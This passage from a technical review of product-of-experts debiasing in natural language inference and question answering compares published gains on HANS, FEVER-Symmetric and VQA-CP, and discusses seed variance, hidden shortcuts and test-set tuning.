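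$$L = \rho^{*} L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1-\rho^{*})\,L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \rho^{*} = \rho^{\,(e_y)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $e_y$ is the ensemble's probability for the correct label, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 1. If $e_y$ is 0.95, $\rho^{*}$ is 0.32 and the ordinary loss dominates, so the main model can learn from an example that would barely affect it under PoE. If $e_y$ is only 0.02, $\rho^{*}$ is 0.98 and the PoE loss dominates, so the method keeps PoE's strong updates on the biased model's confident errors.

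Modarressi and colleagues reran the earlier methods because they could not reproduce some of the published scores. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.7% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 56.5% |
| PoE, TinyBERT | 81.1% | 68.0% | 80.1% | 62.7% |
| PoE and ordinary loss, TinyBERT | 83.3% | 66.6% | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| PoE and ordinary loss, claim-only BERT | – | – | 86.1% | 65.2% |
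| Attribution similarity | 82.8% | 68.1% | 85.5% | 67.0% |

For FEVER, the biased model was a claim-only BERT instead of TinyBERT, and that change accounts for more than half of the improvement over the earlier mixed loss on FEVER-Symmetric. The attributions added 1.8 points, less than the standard deviation of about 2. On MNLI, where the biased model was the same, the attributions added 1.5 points on HANS and lost 0.5 points in-distribution compared with the fixed mixture.

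This control takes the most compute to tune. Training must compute the main model's attributions as it runs, while the frozen biased model's can be computed once in advance. Modarressi and colleagues searched six values of $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$, and the best pair differed between the two tasks. Each combination needs several runs because scores vary widely between runs, which Modarressi and colleagues named as the method's main limitation.

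## How much does it improve accuracy on out-of-distribution tests?

When the biased model targets a known shortcut, PoE training has usually raised scores on the challenge set for that shortcut by one to ten points. It has often lowered BERT's scores on ordinary test data by a point or two.

The next table gives results from Clark and colleagues and from the version of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' paper published in 2020. The score before each arrow is from ordinary training, and the score after it is from PoE. Scores are F1 for AddSent and AddOneSent, the percentage of exactly matching answers for TriviaQA-CP, and accuracy for the rest. TriviaQA-CP ("changing priors") is the test described earlier, on kinds of question left out of the training data. BiDAF is an older reading-comprehension network.

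| Challenge set | Study | Main model | Biased model | Challenge score | In-distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BERT | Word overlap | 62.40 → 67.92 | 84.24 → 82.97 |
| HANS | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | Recurrent network | Word overlap | 50.58 → 53.69 | 78.73 → 76.63 |
| HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | Word overlap and syntax | 61.88 → 66.31 | 84.51 → 84.19 |
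| SNLI hard | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | Hypothesis only | 80.53 → 82.15 | 90.53 → 90.11 |
| SNLI hard | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2020 | InferSent | Hypothesis only | 68.91 → 73.69 | 84.24 → 80.35 |
| MNLI hard (mismatched) | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | Hypothesis only | 77.55 → 79.23 | 84.53 → 84.85 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, 2020 | BERT | Claim only | 56.49 → 66.25 | 85.99 → 86.46 |
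| AddSent | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Sentence matching, all words | 42.54 → 44.41 | 80.61 → 78.22 |
| AddSent | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Sentence matching, no pronouns or numbers | 42.54 → 47.17 | 80.61 → 78.63 |
| AddOneSent | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Sentence matching, no pronouns or numbers | 53.91 → 57.74 | 80.61 → 78.63 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Name tagger | 41.23 → 44.42 | 59.27 → 60.02 |
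| TriviaQA-CP, people | Clark and colleagues, 2019 | BiDAF | Name tagger | 39.69 → 40.58 | 55.26 → 55.20 |

Later papers sometimes contain copying errors. For example, Sanh and colleagues list Clark and colleagues' PoE score on AddSent as 57.64 instead of 47.17, which would triple the gain.

Scores rose on every challenge set, but most stayed far below in-distribution accuracy. On HANS, debiased BERT scored 66% to 68%, while a model that always follows the overlap rule would score 50%. BERT came within ten points of its in-distribution accuracy only on the hard sets, where it had already been close to that before debiasing.

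Other groups have not reproduced the largest gain, 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric. In their work on confidence regularization, Utama and colleagues also used a claim-only biased model and gained 3.8 points, and Xiong and colleagues gained 5.5 before calibrating their biased model. On a second version of the test set, Utama and colleagues gained only 1.1 points (64.4% to 65.5%). The original set has fewer than 1,000 pairs, so sampling error alone gives each score a standard error of at least 1.6 points. On the matched MNLI hard test set, however, a rerun gained 3.0 points, compared with 0.9 for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

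### What the average on HANS hides

A model can gain accuracy on the half of HANS where the overlap rule is wrong just by predicting entailment less often, but it then loses accuracy on the other half. The next table shows the published scores averaged over the three forms of the rule.

| Study | Training | Rule right | Rule wrong | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4% | 26.4% | 62.4% |
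| | Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 69.2% |
| | PoE | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| | Learned mixing | 98.1% | 29.9% | 64.0% |
| | Learned mixing with entropy penalty | 96.1% | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.4% | 25.4% | 61.9% |
| | PoE | 96.0% | 36.6% | 66.3% |
| | Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 90.0% | 48.5% | 69.3% |

The two PoE models have similar overall scores, but debiasing changed Clark and colleagues' model much more. That model gained 45 points where the rule is wrong and lost 34 where it is right. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model gained 11 and lost 2, so it still followed the rule most of the time.

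Part of the difference may arise because Clark and colleagues made entailments count for half of their biased model's training data, though they are only a third of MNLI. This roughly doubles the biased model's odds of entailment, so the best main model halves them to compensate. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' correction may also have been milder because they trained the two models jointly, with the biased model starting out uncertain. Neither group tested these explanations.

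PoE lowered the average accuracy of Clark and colleagues' BERT on the lexical-overlap form by about five points. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 81.3% on non-entailments but fell from 96.3% to 53.7% on entailments. The overall gain came entirely from the subsequence and constituent forms, where ordinary BERT had been right on only 8% and 22% of non-entailments, respectively.

He et al. reported F1 for each label instead of accuracy. A model that always predicts entailment gets an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, and ordinary BERT scored close to that. The biased model here uses the handcrafted overlap features.

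| Form of the rule | Ordinary BERT, entailment | Ordinary BERT, non-entailment | DRiFt, entailment | DRiFt, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 67.2 | 7.8 | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Subsequence | 66.7 | 0.4 | 71.2 | 41.2 |
| Constituent | 68.1 | 11.9 | 75.8 | 61.0 |

Both F1 scores rose for every form, so BERT became better at telling the labels apart. Each form has equal numbers of both labels, so we can calculate accuracy from the F1 scores. It is about 52% for ordinary BERT and 69% for the debiased model. This 17-point gain is about three times Clark and colleagues' gain, mostly because the starting accuracy was lower, and the final accuracy is almost the same.

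The older networks do worse by the same calculation. DRiFt raised DA's average F1 for non-entailment from 0.4 to 40.1, but DA's overall accuracy was still only about 52%, and ESIM's was about 53%. These models had mostly learned to predict non-entailment more often, without learning when to do so. Clark and colleagues' recurrent network was not much better, at 53.7%. The loss can discourage a shortcut, but accuracy improves little if the main model can't learn something else in its place.

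### Reweighting and focal loss on natural data

Reweighting scored slightly higher than PoE on HANS with BERT, at 69.2% compared with 67.9%. The whole advantage came from the lexical-overlap form, where reweighting left average accuracy unchanged while PoE lowered it. The next table compares the methods on the other challenge sets, where the simpler method is reweighting for the question-answering sets and debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ for the rest.

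| Challenge set | Ordinary | Simpler method | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, all words | 42.54 | 42.74 | 44.41 |
| AddSent, no pronouns or numbers | 42.54 | 41.55 | 47.17 |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.23 | 40.14 | 44.42 |
| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.69 | 39.96 | 40.58 |
| SNLI hard, BERT | 80.53 | 83.01 | 82.15 |
| MNLI hard, BERT | 77.55 | 78.92 | 79.23 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 56.49 | 64.02 | 66.25 |

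Much of this pattern follows from how strongly each loss corrects for a given biased prediction. With unlimited data, the best main model under PoE is proportional to $P(k\mid x)/b_k$. Under reweighting ($\gamma = 1$) or debiased focal loss, minimizing the weighted cross-entropy gives

$$p^*_k \propto P(k\mid x)\,(1-b_k)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose the biased model assigns probability 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other two labels. PoE divides the odds of entailment against neutral by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Reweighting divides them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ divides them by $9.5^2$, or about 90. When the biased model strongly favors one label, reweighting is the mildest of the three corrections and focal loss is the strongest.

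The results on the two halves of HANS follow that order. The milder method did better in Clark and colleagues' experiment because PoE had overcorrected on lexical overlap. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiment, PoE had left most of the shortcut in place, so the stronger method did better. When they tuned $\gamma$ on HANS itself, the best value was 3, which raised HANS accuracy to 71.95% and lowered MNLI accuracy to 82.76%.

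In question answering, the labels are positions in a paragraph, and the biased model spreads its probability over many of them because the sentence-matching model gives every word in a sentence the same score. If the correct sentence has 20 words, the correct word gets a probability of at most 0.05, and reweighting multiplies the example's loss by at least 0.95. Nearly every example gets the same weight, so reweighting amounts to ordinary training. Reweighting had the same weakness on the synthetic Excluder data. PoE depends on the ratios between probabilities, so if the biased model gives words in one sentence ten times the probability of words in another, PoE corrects by a factor of ten, however small the probabilities are.

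FEVER-Symmetric may be an intermediate case, because it tests whether a model can tell "supports" from "refutes", while FEVER has a third label, "not enough information". Suppose a claim contains "did not", and the claim-only model gives "refutes" 0.60, "not enough information" 0.35 and "supports" 0.05. PoE then divides the odds of "refutes" against "supports" by 12, while focal loss divides them by 5.6. But if the model gave "refutes" 0.90, focal loss would again correct more strongly, so whether this explanation holds depends on how confident the claim-only model usually was.

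Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the methods by correlating each debiased model's losses with the biased model's losses on the same examples. A lower correlation means the two models make less similar mistakes. PoE had the lower correlation on MNLI, and focal loss had the lower correlation on HANS. In both cases, the method with the lower correlation also scored higher. This confirms that the better method relied less on the shortcut, but doesn't explain why.

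PoE's advantage on FEVER also depends on which method it is compared with. Utama and colleagues tested an older reweighting method from Schuster and colleagues, which sets the weights from word pairs in the claim. Schuster's method matched PoE on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric (both 61.7%) and beat it by a point on the second. It also scored higher on ordinary FEVER data, with 85.5% to PoE's 83.3%.

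Learned mixing with the entropy penalty scored highest in Clark and colleagues' question-answering experiments, with 51.84 on AddSent, 47.77 on questions about places and 44.37 on questions about people. The gap was larger in visual question answering, where ordinary training reached 39.18%, PoE 39.93% and learned mixing with the penalty 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test sets, so these scores overstate what the method would achieve on an unknown test. Learned mixing without the penalty, which needs no such tuning, reached 48.69% in visual question answering but did not improve the score on AddSent.

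### What it costs on ordinary data

Debiasing BERT with an overlap-based biased model lowered its accuracy on MNLI by between 0.3 points (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) and 2.8 points (He and colleagues). Hypothesis-only biased models usually lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by a point or less, but on MNLI's test data, Utama and colleagues found a drop of 1.8 points on the matched set and a gain of 0.8 on the mismatched one. BiDAF's score on SQuAD fell by 2.0 to 2.4 points.

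He and colleagues attribute the loss to the fact that the method is not designed to maximize accuracy on the training distribution, and that the main model learns little from examples that the biased model classifies correctly.

Utama and colleagues found that most of the drop in accuracy on MNLI came from examples the biased model could solve. When they put the biased model back at test time and used the ensemble's prediction, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but performance on HANS was poor again. These results do not show whether the main model gets those examples wrong because it has given up the shortcut or because it never learned the legitimate evidence in them, since the biased model would solve them in either case.

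Deleting the examples altogether shows how harmful losing training data can be. He et al. removed every MNLI example that their handcrafted biased model got right and trained BERT on the rest. It scored 51.7% on MNLI, compared with 81.7% for DRiFt with the same biased model. On HANS, it predicted non-entailment for almost everything, with an average F1 of about 8 for entailment. The deletion left only examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, which reversed the shortcut's correlation with the labels.

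Weaker main models tend to lose more accuracy with PoE. On SNLI, PoE with a hypothesis-only biased model lowered InferSent's accuracy by 3.9 points and BERT's by only 0.4. On mismatched MNLI data, InferSent lost 4.1 points while BERT gained 0.3. Pretraining probably helps BERT because it provides knowledge of language that InferSent has to learn from the examples PoE downweights.

The loss in accuracy can also fall mainly on one label. In QQP, high word overlap suggests a paraphrase, and Utama and colleagues' overlap model alone could solve almost 80% of the training examples. PoE lowered BERT's accuracy on QQP paraphrases from 88.4% to 80.8% and raised it on non-paraphrases from 92.5% to 93.5%. For an application that needs to find duplicate questions, the drop matters much more than the gain.

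### Variation between random seeds

Two runs of ordinary training can differ on HANS by more than PoE's average gain. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment ranged from 5% to 55%, and on pairs that only swap subject and object, from 0% to 66%. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run finds.

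Those 100 runs average about 57% across all six parts of HANS. Ordinary BERT averages about 52% in He and colleagues' paper and about 62% in Clark and colleagues'. Gains over the baseline are therefore hard to compare across papers, even if they use the same model and test.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced the instability to similarities among the test examples. They trained each model ten times and split the variance of its accuracy into two parts:

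$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of test examples and $C_i$ is 1 if the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The first part comes from each example changing independently, and the second from examples changing together.

The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy was 1.51 points on HANS, compared with 0.24 on MNLI. If its answers to different examples had varied independently, the figure for HANS would have been only 0.10, so nearly all of the variation came from answers changing together. Many HANS pairs share a template, and a model that changes its answer to one tends to change its answer to the others. By this measure, the 30,000 pairs in HANS are about as informative as 130 independent ones. The standard deviation was 0.57 points on AddSent and 0.40 on the hard subset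 of SNLI, which people wrote without templates.

Accuracy on MNLI also poorly predicts which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) will do well on HANS. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint using 80% of HANS and tested it on the rest. This raised ordinary BERT's average from 61.6% to 64.3% without any debiasing, but hardly reduced the variation between seeds. Selecting models on the challenge set could therefore add almost three points to a paper's results, about half of PoE's typical gain.

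Averages over several runs are enough to show that PoE improves accuracy on HANS. Utama and colleagues measured an average gain of 8.1 points over five runs. The standard deviations were 1.1 for ordinary BERT and 2.6 for PoE, so the gain is more than six times its standard error. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.4 points over four runs, which is more than four times its standard error.

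Smaller differences are less reliable. Clark and colleagues averaged eight runs because BERT's results on HANS varied widely, and they thought the added complexity of ensembles might increase the variance. If each method had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be 1 point, so reweighting's 1.3-point lead over PoE could easily be chance. Focal loss's 3.0-point lead in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' results is more reliable because the standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.6.

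### A 2026 experiment on SNLI

In April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* tested the idea again, although its method reweights examples instead of multiplying predictions. The main model is ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, trained for two passes over all of SNLI. The biased model has the same architecture but receives only the hypothesis. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, roughly as long as ordinary training.

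Accuracy on SNLI fell by 0.2 points, from 89.30% to 89.10%. The main measure of debiasing, "bias agreement", fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. It is the percentage of test examples for which the main model and the hypothesis-only model predict the same label. PoE with a hypothesis-only biased model lowered BERT's SNLI accuracy by 0.4 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments and by 1.0 in He and colleagues'. The drop in this study is the smallest of the three, but the benefit can't be compared because the study did not test on SNLI hard or HANS.

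A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right, so the ideal agreement is that model's accuracy, not zero. The study gives two values for this accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%. The 57.7% figure is inconsistent with the other results if they all come from the same test set. Two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more than the reported 45.00% agreement.

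With the second value, the debiased model agrees with the biased one about as often as a perfect classifier would. But 45.8% is far below the 61.8% that He and colleagues got from a hypothesis-only BERT, so this biased model probably failed to learn much of the shortcut.

The published weights also don't match the study's formula. An example on which the biased model's confidence is 0.38 gets a weight of 2.74, and one with a confidence of 0.87 gets 0.31, a ratio of almost 9. The formula, with an exponent of 1.5, gives a ratio of about 3.5, and rescaling all the weights by their average would not change that ratio.

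The study's closest equivalent to a challenge set is 150 SNLI test examples that have both a negation word and high word overlap. Of these, 89 are entailments, so the negation cue is often wrong. Accuracy was 78.9% with ordinary training and 82.7% with the new method, a difference of about six examples. The study reports no runs with different seeds, and with so few examples, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

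## Do the gains extend to other shortcuts, and can the tests be trusted?

Removing one shortcut with PoE rarely makes a model robust to others, and it can make the model rely on another shortcut more. Models can score higher on some of the tests by overcorrecting, and researchers have sometimes chosen settings on the same data they used to report results.

### One biased model or several

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT on MNLI against hypothesis cues, against word overlap and syntax, and against both kinds of shortcut at once. The table shows how many points each version gained or lost compared with ordinary training.

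| Shortcuts targeted | PoE, MNLI hard | PoE, HANS | Focal loss, MNLI hard | Focal loss, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis cues | +1.7 | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| Word overlap and syntax | +0.4 | +4.4 | +0.1 | +7.4 |
| Both | +1.1 | +6.2 | +0.8 | +7.2 |

The 1.5-point loss on HANS is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points between ordinary runs, so it may be noise, but removing hypothesis cues did not help with word overlap. Using both biased models kept most of the gain on each test, and accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by only 0.1 points.

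By contrast, debiasing with He and colleagues' hypothesis-only biased model raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 67% (calculated from their F1 scores). The debiased model trained for longer than the ordinary one, but that probably explains little of the gain, because Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained ordinary BERT for 20 passes over the data instead of three and gained only 1.9 points on HANS.

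*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* found that PoE with a hypothesis-only model did not change results on HANS. It also tested a combination of three frozen biased models, one based on word overlap, one on the hypothesis alone and one on sentence length. The next table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI. The word-pattern set contains MNLI examples with words that are strongly associated with an incorrect label.

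| Test set | Ordinary | PoE, overlap | PoE, hypothesis | PoE, length | PoE, all three | Three reweighted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| SNLI hard | 72.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
| MNLI word patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

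With all three biased models in the product, BERT did worse than with ordinary training on every test in the table, but about three points better on two tests outside it. Even with the hypothesis-only model as the only biased model, accuracy fell slightly on the two tests of hypothesis cues.

Double counting could explain why the product failed. Multiplying the biased models' probabilities treats them as independent evidence, so the product counts a cue twice if two of the models learn it. In the earlier two-label example, a second copy of the biased model would leave the main model with odds of 21 to 81 for the correct label, so it would choose the wrong label. A hypothesis-only model has access to the hypothesis's length, so it shares evidence with a model based on sentence length. Hypothesis cues and word overlap have less in common, which may be why Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' combination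 worked. Neither group tested whether double counting explains these results.

The last column comes from training a separate reweighted model for each shortcut and combining their predictions. This avoids double counting during training, but it requires running three full-size models at test time. The study did not compare it with a combination of three ordinary models, so some of the gain may come from combining models rather than from reweighting.

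### Stress tests and low word overlap

The negation test that He and colleagues used, described earlier, is one of several stress tests Naik and colleagues built in 2018. Another, the overlap test, adds "true is true" to a sentence. Both added phrases leave the correct label unchanged but lower the proportion of words the two sentences share. A model that relies on these shortcuts should therefore miss many entailments. The table shows BERT's F1 scores on the label most relevant to each test.

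| Biased model | Negation, entailment | Overlap, entailment | Antonyms, contradiction | Length, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.4 | 19.2 | 66.0 | 83.8 |
| Hypothesis only | 7.3 | 27.5 | 75.4 | 84.1 |
| Bag of words | 17.9 | 18.3 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Handcrafted features | 4.3 | 15.0 | 76.0 | 81.4 |

Debiasing with the handcrafted features, which measure word overlap directly, gave the best results on HANS but lowered BERT's score on the overlap test. He et al. pointed out that the added phrases make the input unlike anything in the training data, so they may cause errors unrelated to the shortcut. The biased models did not fail badly on these tests, which supports that explanation.

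The antonym results are more encouraging. Each of the three biased models raised BERT's score by nine or ten points, although none was designed for antonyms. He et al. suggested that these gains were a by-product of concentrating on hard examples. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, PoE with an overlap model raised accuracy on a similar test from 85.6% to 87.8%.

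HANS tests only pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues tested the whole range by sorting SNLI pairs according to the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. These are the accuracies of ordinary BERT, trained on MNLI:

| Hypothesis words found in premise | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
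| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The strong preference for entailment disappears when even one word differs. At low overlap, BERT has the opposite problem and misses many entailments, such as "A couple sits in the grass" entailing "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues called this the reverse bias. On non-entailments with full overlap, PoE with TinyBERT helped more than the other two methods they tried, but at low overlap it did about as badly as ordinary training. A model can therefore improve on HANS while still using word overlap as a cue at most levels of overlap.

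### Transfer to other NLI datasets

Testing on other datasets avoids this focus on a single shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve datasets, including some that other researchers had converted from tasks such as pronoun resolution. PoE improved accuracy on ten of them by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but lowered it by 0.8 points on matched MNLI and 0.5 points on mismatched MNLI. The researchers had not expected gains on MNLI, because it has much the same shortcuts as SNLI.

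With BERT as the main model, most of the gains were small. The largest were 3.8 points on SciTail, which is based on science questions, and 2.6 on SPR, a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events. The other eight averaged about 0.6 points. With InferSent as the main model, PoE gained 9.2 points on SPR but lost 1.1 on SciTail, so the largest gain with BERT did not carry over to InferSent.

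Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also chose the strength of debiasing separately for almost every target dataset, using that dataset's development data. They argued that this was necessary because the datasets contain different amounts of SNLI's bias. But this tuning means the PoE model was the best of several for each of those targets, while the ordinary model had no such setting to adjust.

Model selection alone can produce gains of this size. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, an ordinary BERT model's accuracy was 1.0 point higher on SICK, 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on DNLI when it was selected using each target's development data rather than MNLI. In the same study, PoE without tuning to the targets lowered the average score on four general NLI tests from 58.0 to between 56.6 and 57.5, depending on the biased model.

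Rajaee and colleagues reported the most favorable result. They tested on WANLI, a dataset whose examples GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers checked, and which has fewer shortcuts than MNLI. PoE with TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on it from 56.9% to 71.6% and RoBERTa's from 59.7% to 73.4%. These gains would be strong evidence of broad robustness if other groups reproduced them. But the other two methods gained only one or two points, and the paper doesn't explain why PoE did so much better.

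### Switching to a hidden shortcut

These scores show whether a model got more answers right, but not how it reached them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks in which they could measure a model's reliance on a shortcut separately from its skill at the task. Each task has two labels and requires comparing two sequences. Three use lists of numbers:

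- **Greater number:** is the first number in one list larger than the first number in the other?
- **Sum of numbers:** do the first five numbers in one list have a larger sum than those in the other?
- **Factorization:** is the sum of the first five numbers in either list divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use sentences and involve synonyms and antonyms, logical statements with "and" and "or", and pronouns that only common sense can resolve.

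Ravichander and colleagues planted two shortcuts in each training set. The targeted shortcut is a word or number associated with one label. In the synonym task, for instance, replacing "hate" with "like" in the template sentence signals entailment. The hidden shortcut is a feature of both sequences together, such as whether two sentences begin with the same added phrase. The biased model used only the targeted shortcut, and gave each label a probability of 0.5 when that shortcut was absent.

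To measure reliance, they made the two shortcuts independent of each other and of the correct answer. For the targeted shortcut $w_1$, the probability of a prediction $\hat y$ is then

$$P(\hat y\mid w_1)=\sum_t\sum_{w_2}P(\hat y\mid w_1,w_2,t)\,P(w_2)\,P(t),$$

where $w_2$ is the hidden shortcut and $t$ is the evidence for the correct answer. A model that ignores the shortcut will agree with it about 50% of the time, however good or bad it is at the task. A model that always follows it will agree 100% of the time. HANS cannot separate the two in this way, because a wrong answer there may come from the shortcut or from a lack of skill.

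The researchers compared reweighting, PoE and confidence regularization, using BERT and averaging over five runs. PoE almost completely removed reliance on the targeted shortcut, lowering agreement with it from 85–99% to 48–50%. The next table shows agreement with the hidden shortcut, followed by accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Hidden, ordinary | Hidden, reweighting | Hidden, PoE | Hidden, confidence regularization | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PoE |
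|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Sum of numbers | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Factorization | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Logic | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Common sense | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

PoE increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks, and in three of them BERT followed it almost every time. Accuracy on examples without shortcuts rose by more than half a point only in the synonym task. Confidence regularization caused a smaller shift to the hidden shortcut, but it did not improve accuracy on any task.

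The Bayes argument predicts this switch, because a shortcut that the biased model doesn't capture counts as task evidence. In ordinary training, the targeted shortcut already gives low loss on many examples, so learning another would lower the main model's loss only a little. Once the biased model accounts for that shortcut, learning the hidden one is often the easiest way to lower the loss further. This differs from the cancelling that Clark and colleagues found, in which the main model learns to offset the biased model's errors.

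Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden shortcut from the training data to see whether BERT would learn the task when it had no other shortcut. On examples without the targeted shortcut, PoE raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.2%, but lowered it on the sum task from 85.3% to 69.8%. On factorization and common sense, BERT's accuracy stayed close to 50% with every method. They concluded that debiasing can help only when the model is able to learn the task.

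Their measure of difficulty supports this for the number tasks. It is the length of the coded message used earlier to measure compression, so one bit per example means the model learned nothing useful. The length was about 0.24 bits per example for the greater-number task, 0.43 for the sum task and 1.00 for factorization. For the three sentence tasks, the measure used only 476 examples and came to about one bit each time, even for the logic task that BERT later learned almost perfectly. It therefore doesn't explain the differences between the sentence tasks.

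On the synonym task, PoE and reweighting worked better with more training data. Models trained with either method relied more on the hidden shortcut as the share of wrong training labels grew. DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks.

The main limitation is that the researchers planted both shortcuts in small, artificial datasets. They acknowledged that real datasets may contain many shortcuts and mislabeled examples. The evidence of switching in natural data is mixed. In the three-shortcut experiment on MNLI, PoE with the overlap model lost 3.8 points on the word-pattern set but only 0.7 on ordinary data, which is consistent with BERT coming to rely more on hypothesis cues. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' overlap model slightly improved accuracy on MNLI hard.

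A hidden shortcut can matter even if it is rare. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) made actors' names predict the sentiment of film reviews. When only 1% of the training data contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong sentiment. Researchers could easily miss a pattern that rare when listing shortcuts for a biased model.

### Choosing settings on the test set

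Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the entropy penalty on the test sets. They had considered using development data with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had any. Ordinary PoE has no such setting, and they did not tune the main models further, so their PoE results don't rely on test-set tuning.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examined the problem on VQA-CP, the visual question-answering test on which learned mixing made its largest gains. The designers of VQA-CP split the data so that the common answers to each question type in training would be uncommon in the test. For many question types, an answer's frequency in the test is roughly the inverse of its frequency in training. The study therefore tried random guessing, with each answer's probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. The next table gives accuracy by question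 type.

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| Learned mixing | 72.8% | 14.6% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Learned mixing with entropy penalty | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% |
| Random guessing, frequencies inverted | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing without looking at the image beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Learned mixing with the penalty gained 30 points over the ordinary model on yes/no questions but only three on the "other" questions, where guessing fails. So most of its overall gain came from questions where a model can score well just by avoiding the usual answer.

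Tuning on such a test favors overcorrection. If the shortcut is wrong in every test case, a model that reverses the shortcut would score higher than one that ignores it. The model trained with an overconfident biased model in the two-label example reverses the shortcut in this way.

Accuracy on ordinary data should reveal the problem, but on VQA-CP researchers usually measured it after retraining the model on a more balanced split of the data. The study instead held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training examples and tested the trained model on them without retraining it. One deliberately crude method, which ruled out the ordinary model's first choice, raised accuracy on yes/no test questions from 43% to 82% but lowered overall accuracy on the held-out examples from 64.7% to 30.9%.

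### What HANS and the hard sets reward

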